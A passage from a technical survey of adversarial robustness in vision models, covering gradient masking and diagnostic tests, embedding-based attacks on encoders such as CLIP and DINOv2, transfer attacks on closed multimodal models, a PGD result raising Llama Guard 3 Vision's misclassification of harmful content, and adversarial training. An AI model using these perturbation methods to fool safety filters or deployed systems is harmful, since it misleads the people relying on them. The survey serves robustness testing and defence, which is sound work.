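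Some of the original attacks did not account for every cause of gradient masking. ME-Net removes random pixels and reconstructs them with a method that has no usable derivative. Its designers attacked it using BPDA without averaging over the randomness, and the model kept 35% accuracy. Averaging 40 gradients at each step reduced this to 15%.

Other evaluations stopped the attack too early. One ensemble had a reported accuracy of 48.4% after ten PGD steps of ε/10, which can move a channel only halfway across its allowed range. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell further to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps and 7% with three repeats. A different attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and moves towards the original, reduced it to zero.

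An attack's loss can also rise without bringing the input closer to being misclassified. One defence has a detector for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Its designers tested it with an attack that maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 1, adding 3 to both raises this loss from 1 to 4 without changing the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and maximised its lead over all other classes, which reduced accuracy under attack from 55% to 37%.

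In one evaluation, PGD succeeded on 8.5% of images with cross-entropy and on over 32% with the margin loss, an unusually large gap. The problem was that the code used the gradient itself instead of its sign, so it barely moved images that the network classified confidently.

The defence by Xiao and colleagues deliberately breaks the gradient. Each layer keeps only its largest values, so tiny changes to the image make the output jump. AutoAttack reduced the defence's accuracy to 18.5%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients at 20,000 random points around the current image, and reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks had therefore missed many errors that an attack adapted to the defence could find.

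### Diagnostic tests

Testers can look for such failures by comparing results that should come out in a known order. Athalye and colleagues list several of these comparisons.

The easiest check is to run PGD with more steps and restarts. Accuracy should not rise. If it falls, the earlier attack had not converged, and the tester should keep adding steps and restarts until accuracy levels off. If it rises, the search may be oscillating, or the code may be checking only the final image instead of the image at every step. PGD should also lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM does. If it doesn't, it has probably become stuck.

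The next test increases ε until accuracy should be close to zero. When ε is half the brightness range, an attack can turn every image into the same grey image, to which a deterministic classifier can give only one label. With ten equally common classes, its true robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 10%. A defence that uses error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at this ε. Its designers took the falling curve as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have fallen much further. Tramèr and colleagues later reduced the defence's accuracy at ε = 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

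White-box attacks must also lower accuracy more than black-box attacks, because a white-box attacker has more information. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed this test in its designers' own results, with 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but 67% under a transfer attack. Beating a weak transfer attack proves little, so attacks that query the model directly are a better comparison.

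Finally, the loss that PGD reaches must exceed the loss under random noise of the same size. Noise uses no gradients, so if PGD does no better, the gradients are not helping it. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 10⁵ or more random points per image. If any of these causes an error on an image where PGD found none, the gradient search has failed.

This last test needs a control when the model's output is random. Tramèr and colleagues found a random model that misclassified the same unperturbed image in 5–10% of runs. At a 5% error rate, 100 runs would produce at least one error 99.4% of the time, even without a perturbation.

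### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They describe a deterministic CIFAR-10 network with a new kind of layer, attacked with a perturbation budget of 8/255 unless the table gives another.

| Test | Original attack | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unperturbed images | 91% | 91% |
| Accuracy, FGSM | 57% | 46% |
| Accuracy, PGD, 10 steps, 1 start | 61% | 25% |
| Accuracy, PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 66% | 14% |
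| Accuracy, PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 54% | 12% |
| Accuracy, same PGD attack at ε = 0.5 | 41% | 0% |
| Accuracy, black-box query attack | 38% | 38% |
| Average loss, random noise | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Average loss, PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 1.2 | 5.8 |

The original attack fails every test. Extra steps raised accuracy from 61% to 66%, and FGSM lowered accuracy more than either run. Restarts lowered accuracy to 54%, so a single start was not enough. At ε = 0.5 the attack left 41% accuracy, at least 31 points above the true value. The query attack reduced accuracy to 38% at the normal budget, and PGD reached a lower average loss than random noise.

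A tester who saw only this column could conclude only that robust accuracy is at most 38%. Suppose the tester then discovers that the new layer rounds its values. Applying BPDA to that layer puts all the comparisons in the right order and lowers the upper bound to 12%. Athalye and colleagues caution that their warning signs may not reveal every case of masking, so a stronger attack might lower the bound further.

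### A recent defence and its re-evaluation

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) that combines several of these difficulties. The network processes noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and predicts the class from several of its layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by subtracting each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracting each class's highest remaining score across the layers. Each class's final score is the third-highest of the results, so a single fooled layer cannot decide the label alone.

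*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had defeated several combinations of weak defences and found them little stronger than their individual parts. But the new defence did well against AutoAttack, and it had another property associated with robust models. When an attack with no limit on perturbation size changed a blank image to make the network predict "cat", cat-like features appeared in the image.

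Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained networks with the official code and attacked them at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps. The researchers then computed perturbations on a version that replaced CrossMax with a simple average and applied them to the real model, which reduced its accuracy to 32.6%. EOT lowered this to 27.5%, and a margin loss with more steps and more averaging lowered it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, their best attacks reduced accuracy from 47.9% to 13.6%.

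Existing tests would have revealed the masking. The loss around an image had sharp spikes, and averaging over the randomness partly smoothed them out. Zhang and colleagues also used a test by Zimmermann and colleagues that retrains the last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. The defence's original evaluation code passed this test only 60% of the time.

The new results come from 100 test images, so an accuracy of 11% has a standard error of about 3 points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also reported higher figures, including 72% on CIFAR-10, for unreleased models that Zhang and colleagues could not test.

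An earlier version of the re-evaluation also had an error, which Fort found. The code ran several attacks in sequence and measured each attack's budget from the previous attack's output, so perturbations could be ten times too large. For the corrected PGD attack, the researchers saved the perturbed images and tested them with a separate script.

### Automating the checks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, tests whether AI agents can break published defences. According to Talluri, the best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but 13% of real implementations, while a stronger language model succeeded on 54% and 21%, respectively. These results are for 2025 models, so they may understate what current agents can do.

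Talluri's tool, Auto-ART, screens for gradient masking before it runs attacks that need more compute. It flags a model if at least two of three measurements are too high: the average length of the gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise. Talluri reports that the tool detected 92% of 12 known cases of masking. However, he chose the threshold for gradient length to reach that rate on the same cases, so the result isn't an independent test. The gradient-length check would also miss a saturated network, whose gradients are close to zero.

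A second screen compares the distance between classes in the encoder's feature space with the spread within each class. It ranked ten CIFAR-10 networks in a similar order to AutoAttack and took about 12 seconds of GPU time per model, compared with 360 for AutoAttack. The score can help decide which models to test first, but computing it does not involve searching for adversarial examples.

Auto-ART also attacks models under several norms. For the same ten networks, accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst norm than under ℓ∞. Such a gap can occur without masking.

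### What the path of an attack reveals

Durgule's comparison of loss curves and steps to failure used 3,000 correctly classified images for each of three small networks. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 of the brightness range.

The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, which ended at averages of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this similarity with their robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2, which was 8.4% for one and 68.2% for the other. But the loss curves came from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the networks had similar robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%. Similar curves are unsurprising at that budget, so the comparison is weak evidence that loss curves cannot distinguish models of different robustness.

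Gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps, averaged 0.758 at the first step for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The more robust network had the less consistent gradients, so smooth gradients are a poor sign of robustness.

The number of attack steps before failure clearly distinguished the network with ordinary training, which usually failed after one step. On the network trained at 0.2, many images survived the whole attack. The two adversarially trained networks probably differed much less from each other. In the main robustness test at 0.1, about 85% and 89% of the images they had classified correctly survived. Larger encoders may behave differently.

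The path of the loss is more useful for checking the attack itself. If the loss is still rising at the last step, PGD needs more steps. On the defence by Xiao and colleagues, the loss fluctuated wildly during 400 steps of PGD, which led Tramèr and colleagues to look for a better attack.

### What a robustness report must state

Readers need enough detail to repeat the attack and look for these failures. A report should give:

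- the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows, including how the model generates its randomness
- the loss, step size, number of steps and restarts, and the number of gradients averaged at each step
- accuracy at a range of budgets, up to one where it should be near zero, and the results of the other diagnostic tests
- how the adaptive attack deals with each part of the defence, and which other attacks failed
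- the number of test images and how the researchers chose them, with the statistical uncertainty
- where to find the code, the trained model and the perturbed images

The main robustness figure should count an image as robust only if every attack on it fails, as AutoAttack does. Athalye and colleagues also advise against limiting the attacker's computing time, because a defence that only slows an attack from one second to ten does not make the model more robust.

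## Attacking an encoder without labels

The attacks described so far increase a loss that compares a model's output with the correct label. A pretrained encoder outputs only features, and different developers attach different heads to it, so there may be no label to use. CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with captions and give matching pairs similar embeddings, while DINOv2 learns from images alone. PGD can attack all three if a distance between feature vectors replaces the label-based loss.

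These encoders are usually vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and output a vector for each, called a patch token. Many also output a class token that summarises the whole image.

### Distances between embeddings

If f(x) is the embedding of the original image, an untargeted attack solves

max over δ in S of D(f(x + δ), f(x)),

where D is a distance. A targeted attack picks another image x_t and minimises D(f(x + δ), f(x_t)) instead. If it succeeds, the encoder gives a photograph of a dog roughly the embedding of, say, a photograph of a bus. Neither version needs any knowledge of the head.

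The usual choices for D are the ℓ2 distance and one based on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors u and v of length 1,

‖u − v‖₂² = 2 − 2cos(u, v),

so both rank perturbations in the same order. They differ when lengths vary. Doubling an embedding from (1, 0) to (2, 0) produces an ℓ2 distance of 1 but leaves the cosine at 1. A head that rescales embeddings to unit length, as CLIP's zero-shot classifier does, would not notice the change, so an ℓ2 attack can spend part of its budget on nothing.

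When all embeddings share a large common component, cosine similarity can stay high even if the part specific to an image changes completely. Suppose the common component has length 3 and the specific part has length 1, at right angles to it. Reversing the specific part still leaves a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) therefore subtracts the average embedding first, which would make the cosine in this example −1. In the paper's tests on four encoders, this centring lowered accuracy under attack by only 0.2 to 3.0 percentage points. Centring may matter more for interpreting the similarity score than for finding the perturbation.

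Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of distance made a larger difference in *As Firm As Their Foundations*. They ran 250 steps against a CLIP encoder at 8/255 and tested the perturbed images on SAN, a CLIP-based segmentation model that labels every pixel. SAN's score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 54.1 to 34.3 with an ℓ2 loss and to 6.1 with a cosine loss.

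Part of the cosine attack's advantage came from treating each patch separately. A version that joined all the patch tokens into one vector was weaker, though it still beat ℓ2. The average gap between the two losses fell from about 23 points on encoders trained to match images with captions to 11 on encoders trained to classify images. Hu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training, which compares embeddings by angle, makes their direction more meaningful than their length.

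### Why the search needs a random start

An untargeted feature attack cannot start from the original image. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. The gradient of the squared distance is

∇‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂² = 2Jᵀ(f(x + δ) − f(x)),

which is zero at δ = 0 because the two embeddings are equal. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never moves, and the encoder appears perfectly robust. Cosine similarity has the same problem, since it is at its maximum of 1 there. The ordinary ℓ2 distance has a kink at zero and no gradient at all, and software may return either zero or an error value.

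A small random perturbation is enough to start the search. Near the original image, the embedding changes by about Jδ, so the gradient is about 2JᵀJδ. If the encoder stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and another by 1, the gradient weights them 9 to 1. Repeated steps therefore turn even a poor starting direction towards the directions that change the embedding most. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) also starts from noise when it maximises the embedding shift, but it does this as a defence, on images that an attacker may already have altered.

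The pseudocode from Pulfer and colleagues starts the attack at the original image, where it would stay if the arithmetic were exact. Their attack evidently did move, perhaps because of rounding errors or a random start in the actual code. A tester who copies such pseudocode should check that the embedding distance rises after the first few steps.

Targeted attacks don't have this problem, because the original and target embeddings already differ. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts its targeted attack from δ = 0.

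### What an embedding shift does to the output

A head h has Lipschitz constant L if

‖h(z′) − h(z)‖₂ ≤ L‖z′ − z‖₂

for every pair of embeddings z and z′. If a depth-estimation head has L = 2 metres per unit of embedding distance, a shift of 0.1 can change its estimate by at most 0.2 metres. For a linear head, L is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector. For a deep head, the values of L that anyone can prove are often far too large to be useful.

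For a classifier, the bound applies to the scores, and a small change in scores can switch the label. In zero-shot classification, CLIP compares an image's embedding z with the embeddings of several captions, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the caption with the largest dot product. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, the right caption t₁ leads a wrong caption t₂ by 0.05, and the two caption vectors are 0.8 apart. A shift Δ changes the lead by

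(t₁ − t₂)·Δ, which is at most 0.8‖Δ‖₂ in size.

A shift of 0.05/0.8, or about 0.063, therefore closes the gap if it points in the worst direction. Keeping the perturbed embedding at unit length barely changes the required shift. The embedding has to turn by only about 3.6°, which leaves its cosine similarity to the original at 0.998.

Shifts in most other directions would change the lead much less. In a 512-dimensional embedding, a random shift would typically have to be about 23 times longer to have the same effect, and a shift at right angles to t₁ − t₂ would not change the lead. Embedding distance alone therefore doesn't show whether the output is wrong.

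Attacks can shift the output of an undefended encoder by far more than 0.063. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the class token of a small DINOv2 encoder, the token's cosine similarity to its original value fell to −0.8, a distance of about 1.9 between unit vectors. An attack on the patch tokens moved the class token less, to a cosine of −0.3, but caused more classification errors.

Large embedding shifts can also reveal an attack. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) reports that the average CLIP embedding of attacked images moves further from that of clean images as the perturbation budget grows. Its detector compares each image with a small set of captions. An adaptive attack could include the detector in its loss.

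### Class token or patch tokens

Pulfer and colleagues trained separate heads for classification and segmentation on the same frozen DINOv2 encoder. They ran 50 PGD steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and set all attacks to the same root-mean-square distortion, about 2.6 brightness levels per channel. The table compares attacks on the encoder's tokens with attacks through each head.

| What the attack targets | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
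|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Class token | 7.9% | 19.2 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| Class and patch tokens | 2.0% | 13.3 |
| Classification head's output | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Segmentation head's output | 40.6% | 9.2 |

Attacking the patch tokens lowered performance on each task almost as much as attacking through that task's own head. By contrast, the attack through the segmentation head still left classification accuracy at 40.6%. Perturbing the features directly is therefore a better test of an encoder that will serve several heads.

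The attack's effect also depends on which layer it targets. Attacking the patch tokens of the fifth of 12 layers left 72.6% classification accuracy, compared with 0.1% for the last layer. Hu and colleagues, however, got better results by attacking all layers together than by attacking only the last one. Both heads in the first experiment read the last layer of the same encoder that was attacked, whereas Hu and colleagues needed perturbations that would also work on other models.

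### How far one attack carries across tasks

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) computes the perturbation with 250 steps of the Adam optimiser, clipping it to the budget after each step. One loss uses the ℓ2 distance between embeddings. Another targets the attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others.

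At a budget of 2/255, the embedding loss changed the predictions of three classifiers on 96.5% to 98.1% of images, compared with 99.8% to 100% for PGD with the correct labels. At 8/255, it reduced CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 0.1%. These results show that maximising the distance between embeddings works well when the attacker has access to the encoder and computes a new perturbation for each image, although *AdvCLIP* had warned in 2023 that this alone might not work because the feature space is so complex.

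The next table gives their results at 8/255 on three other tasks. The captioning model is BLIP-2, which has a CLIP encoder, and its score, CIDEr, measures similarity to human captions. Segmentation and depth use DINOv2. Higher numbers are better for captions and segmentation but worse for depth.

| Task | No attack | Embedding loss | Attention loss | Attack through the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
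| Captions, BLIP-2 | 1.29 | 0.19 | 0.08 | not tested |
| Segmentation overlap, base encoder | 0.45 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Depth error, small encoder | 0.49 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 2.60 |
| Depth error, base encoder | 0.46 | 1.07 | 1.35 | 2.74 |

The encoder attack nearly destroyed segmentation without using the segmentation head. It roughly doubled or tripled the depth error, while an attack through the depth head raised it about five- to sixfold. Silva and colleagues think that a loss on the overall embedding misses the spatial relations between patches, which depth depends on. The attention loss did better on the larger encoder but was still much less effective than the attack through the depth head. An encoder attack could therefore make a controller that needs accurate distances look considerably safer than it is.

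### Vision-language models

A vision-language model passes an encoder's features to a language model, which writes a description or answers questions. PaliGemma, for example, combines the encoder SigLIP with the language model Gemma. Pulfer and colleagues attacked only SigLIP, at the same distortion as in the DINOv2 experiment. PaliGemma's caption score fell from 131.4 to 16.4, on a scale 100 times larger than the one above. Its accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions, from 72.5% to 38.7% on questions with numerical answers, and from 76.9% to 41.6% on other questions.

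Guessing gives the right answer to about half of yes-or-no questions if both answers are equally common, so the 76.0% overstates how much visual information survived. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with LLaVA, another vision-language model. When images were perturbed using a smaller CLIP encoder than LLaVA's own, LLaVA's caption score fell from 106.9 to 57.0, but its question-answering accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 37.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models learn to answer some questions from the wording alone.

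If the search is strong enough, attacking the full model should do at least as much damage as attacking its encoder. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* used PGD to raise the output loss of two complete models on 500 questions. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 42.8% to 33.0% for Llama 3.2 Vision. The number of steps ranged from 5 at the smallest budget to 30 at the largest.

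These modest drops probably reflect a weak attack. Llama's accuracy was higher at 128/255 than at 8/255, and LLaVA still scored 67.4% at 128/255, a budget large enough to turn every image grey. Neither result is proof alone, because some questions can be answered without the image and the scoring accepted any answer that contained a correct answer or was part of one. Llama's score on clean images was also far below the 75.2% that Meta had reported, a gap the researchers attribute mainly to their own setup.

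The same paper cites stronger results. Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein showed in 2023 that perturbations of 1/255 could control the captions of OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model. In Meta's own tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety filter, PGD at 8/255 raised the filter's misclassification rate for harmful content from 21% to 70%.

### Transfer to other encoders and closed models

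A perturbation that defeats one encoder may barely affect another. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on the iBOT encoder, at a distortion about two and a half times that of their main tests. Classification accuracy on the perturbed images was 0.1% with iBOT but 85.5% with DINOv2. A stronger transfer method, which applies random transformations to parts of the image during the search, lowered accuracy with DINOv2 to 39.2%. Silva and colleagues also found that perturbations transferred weakly from CLIP to other image-and-text models.

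Attacks on closed commercial models usually combine several surrogates and aim for a target image. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) does this with groups of CLIP encoders and reports high success rates on commercial models. In a typical test, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) pairs 1,000 photographs with randomly chosen targets, uses three CLIP encoders to perturb the originals, and tries the results on 15 other models.

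An attack that matches the target more closely on the surrogates can transfer less well. Li and colleagues tested attacks that matched either the whole perturbed image or random crops of it to the target. Matching whole images brought the embeddings closest together but had the lowest success rate on the commercial models, probably because the perturbation overfitted to the surrogates. With crops, they reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

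*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) attributes limited transfer partly to losses that use only the class token. Its attack also groups the patch tokens and matches these groups to the target's. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) extend this method in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They relax the matching for groups that have no good counterpart and vary brightness and colour during the search. They report that the extended attack consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks on open and closed models.

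Reported success rates depend heavily on the scoring rule, because the model writes free text and a scorer has to rate how closely its answer resembles the target. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports results at a strict similarity threshold of 0.8 for both M-Attack, the crop-based attack by Li and colleagues, and its own method, PRAF-Attack.

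| Target model | M-Attack | PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 13.2% | 30.7% |

M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 22.4%, far below the rate of over 90% in the original paper. Newer models were harder to fool in the GPT and Gemini families but not in the Claude family. PRAF-Attack's lead may also come partly from using five surrogate models, including DINOv2, while M-Attack used three CLIP encoders.

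A strict threshold for targeted success can miss other damage. Li and colleagues examined the responses to failed attacks by earlier methods and found that many were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Vague responses made up 6% to 21% of these failures for GPT-4o and 45% to 76% for Gemini 2.0. The images did not produce the target description, but they could still have made the answer useless.

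### When an encoder attack misjudges the full system

An attacker with access to the whole system can try any perturbation an encoder attack might find, and can also pick those to which the head is most sensitive. An encoder attack that leaves the output intact is therefore only weak evidence that the system is safe. The next test should run PGD through the head, using a loss that measures the error that matters, such as a wrong movement by a robot. Attacking the encoder can sometimes be enough, although, as Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) showed in *ADVLA* by disrupting a robot model's actions through its visual features alone.

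Attacking a public encoder can overstate the risk to a deployed system that uses a different version. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on the original DINOv2 and applied them to versions fine-tuned for ImageNet. Accuracy on the perturbed images was 0.2% for the original encoder with a trained head, 10.4% when fine-tuning added only small adapter matrices, and 92.4% when it updated all the weights. Full fine-tuning blocked most of the transferred attack, but an attacker with the new weights could run PGD on them directly. Making the embedding itself harder to move requires fine-tuning the encoder on perturbed images.

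Image processing before the encoder can also weaken an attack. Pulfer and colleagues saved their perturbed images as ordinary files and reloaded them before testing, but they say the perturbations do not withstand resizing or flipping. Hu and colleagues found that resizing the image at random during the search made their attacks much stronger. A test of a deployed system should therefore include the system's real processing steps in the search, using the methods for random or non-differentiable steps where necessary.

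## Training encoders to withstand perturbations

In adversarial training, a network learns from images that an attack has just perturbed to fool it. The method remained effective when Athalye and colleagues re-tested published defences, and the most robust encoders in later papers still depend on it.

### One training step

Each step attacks a batch of images and then updates the network:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
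    δ ← PGD perturbation that raises L(θ, x + δ, y), with θ fixed
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ, with δ fixed
    θ ← θ − (learning rate)·g
```

Mądry and colleagues run PGD from only one random starting point per image on each pass through the data, because the next pass will use a new one.

The update treats δ as a constant, although PGD computed it for the current θ and would produce a different one after the update. Danskin's theorem explains why this can work. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss over perturbations in the allowed set S. If the loss is continuously differentiable and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, the gradient of φ equals the gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with respect to θ, with δ* fixed. A small change in θ affects φ directly and by moving δ*, but the second effect is zero to first order because no small allowed move away from a maximum raises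 the loss.

For a linear classifier with labels y of +1 and −1, the gradient of the worst margin equals the gradient of the margin at the attacked input, held fixed. The worst margin is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁, and its gradient with respect to w is yx − ε·sign(w). The attack produces x* = x − εy·sign(w). If x* stays fixed, the gradient of y(w·x*) is yx*, which equals yx − ε·sign(w) because y² = 1.

Deep networks meet the theorem's conditions only roughly. Common components such as ReLU and max-pooling are not differentiable everywhere, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Suppose θ is a single number and two perturbations give losses of 1 + θ and 0.9 − 2θ. At θ = 0 the first loss is higher, but if PGD finds the second perturbation, the update increases θ. At θ = 0.05 the second loss has fallen to 0.8, while the worst loss has risen to 1.05.

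A tie between perturbations causes the same problem even when the search is perfect. If the second loss were 1 − 2θ, the two perturbations would tie for worst at θ = 0, and a descent step on the second loss would still raise the maximum. Mądry and colleagues don't mention ties when they summarise the theorem, but they report that the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily, which suggests that steps that raise the maximum don't outweigh those that lower it.

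With seven PGD steps, each update needs eight forward and backward passes instead of one. Computation increases somewhat less than eightfold because the attack doesn't need parameter gradients. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for a training step with a 10-step attack at nine times the normal amount.

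### How adversarial training fails

A one-step attack would reduce the computation to two passes, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network's accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses while it continues to resist the one-step attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) shows a run at 16/255 in which this happened during the ninth pass through the training data.

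Lin links the collapse to abnormal examples, which are training perturbations that fail to mislead the network. Training on them distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them. The two-channel example of PGD shows how an attack can fail, since the full-size step landed on a harmless corner while errors remained elsewhere in the square. A network can lower its training loss by making only those corners safe. Lin reports that suppressing the abnormal examples prevents the collapse.

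Training against PGD avoids this failure but can still cause robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on new ones. The usual remedy is early stopping. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) hold back 1,024 training images, attack them with 40 steps of PGD after each epoch and keep the checkpoint that does best.

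They also report that adding images from a good generative model eliminates robust overfitting. Their largest run drew 40,000 generated images per epoch for 2,000 epochs from a pool of 50 million, so each appeared only 1.6 times on average. Each of the 50,000 original photographs appeared about 400 times, but these photographs made up only a fifth of every batch.

The protection is also specific to the perturbations used in training. Wang and colleagues trained separate CIFAR-10 networks for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, and Talluri found much lower accuracy when the attacker could choose the norm. In their PGD tests, Mądry and colleagues found that an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks also kept good accuracy under large ℓ2 perturbations, but PGD misses some of that network's errors.

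### TRADES and the cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust accuracy counts an image as an error if the network misclassifies it either without an attack or after a perturbation. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of images without an attack, and 20 steps of PGD changed its correct answer on another 41.5%.

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives each kind of error its own term:

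min over θ of E[L(θ, x, y) + β·max over δ in S of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))],

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The KL divergence, Σ pᵢ(x)·log(pᵢ(x)/pᵢ(x + δ)), is zero when the two lists match and grows as they separate. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary images, and the second penalises any change under attack, right or wrong. The second term doesn't use the label, so it can also train on unlabelled images. As with the feature attacks on encoders, the search has to start from a random point.

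The weight β sets the balance between the two terms of the loss. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, which an attack lowers to 0.6. The first term is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so the total is 0.56 with β = 2 and 1.24 with β = 5. A network that always answered 50–50 would have a loss of 0.69 in both cases, so at β = 5 it would score better than this fairly accurate network. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme version of this problem when they trained very small networks against PGD. The networks settled on predicting one class for every image, although they could learn the task from unperturbed images.

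Researchers disagree about whether better robustness must lower ordinary accuracy. It doesn't have to if images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, because the allowed sets around them never overlap and a classifier exists that labels every image in those sets correctly. If two images of different classes are closer than that, the same perturbed image can belong to both allowed sets, and any label is wrong for one of them.

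Even if such a classifier exists, training may not find it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that fragile features help to classify ordinary images, so a network that stops using them loses information. The fall in accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% in the original CIFAR-10 experiments fits this account.

Later results show that the loss of ordinary accuracy can be much smaller. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a transformer with several values of β. Raising β from 2 to 3 lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.21% to 94.35% and raised robust accuracy from 71.22% to 71.31%. Raising it further to 6 lowered both, to 93.07% and 70.69%. Some trade-off is common for a given network and dataset, but more data and larger networks have raised both accuracies together.

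### More data, better images and larger networks

Wang and colleagues list CIFAR-10 networks trained without extra images, with AutoAttack accuracy between 53.4% and 57.1%. Adding generated images to the training data raised this above 60%, although the generators were trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set.

The clearest evidence that image quality matters comes from replacing only the generator. An earlier team had trained a WideResNet-28-10 network with a million images from DDPM, an early diffusion model, and reached 60.73% robust accuracy and 87.33% accuracy on unperturbed images. Wang and colleagues used almost the same procedure, with the same network, batch size and number of epochs, but with images from EDM, a newer diffusion model. Robust accuracy rose to 63.96% and accuracy on unperturbed images to 91.43%. People cannot tell the two models' images apart, but EDM's are statistically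 closer to real ones.

More generated images and larger networks also helped. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% robust accuracy, and 93.25% accuracy on unperturbed images, by training the larger WideResNet-70-16 for longer on 50 million generated images. They lacked the resources to repeat every experiment, but five runs of one smaller configuration varied by only about 0.1 points.

A generator trained on a broader dataset can help even more. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 23.4% with images from a generator trained only on that dataset to 31.3% with images from a generator trained on all of ImageNet. The second generator draws on photographs outside TinyImageNet, so this gain isn't available to someone who has only the small dataset.

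Vision transformers depend on generated images even more heavily. Wu and colleagues trained one for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures and tested it with 40 steps of PGD:

| Share of generated images | Unperturbed | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The last row used no real photographs directly. Bartoldson and colleagues similarly reached 71.7% under AutoAttack with a WideResNet trained only on generated images.

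In their original experiments, Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss, and they argued that separating whole neighbourhoods takes a more complicated boundary than separating single points. The activation function may matter too. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply this function bends, and robust accuracy was highest when its largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. However, they trained each setting only once, and the networks of Wang and Bartoldson and their colleagues use SiLU, whose largest second derivative is only 0.5. These results don't show whether a sharper function would improve those much larger training runs.

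### How far scale can go

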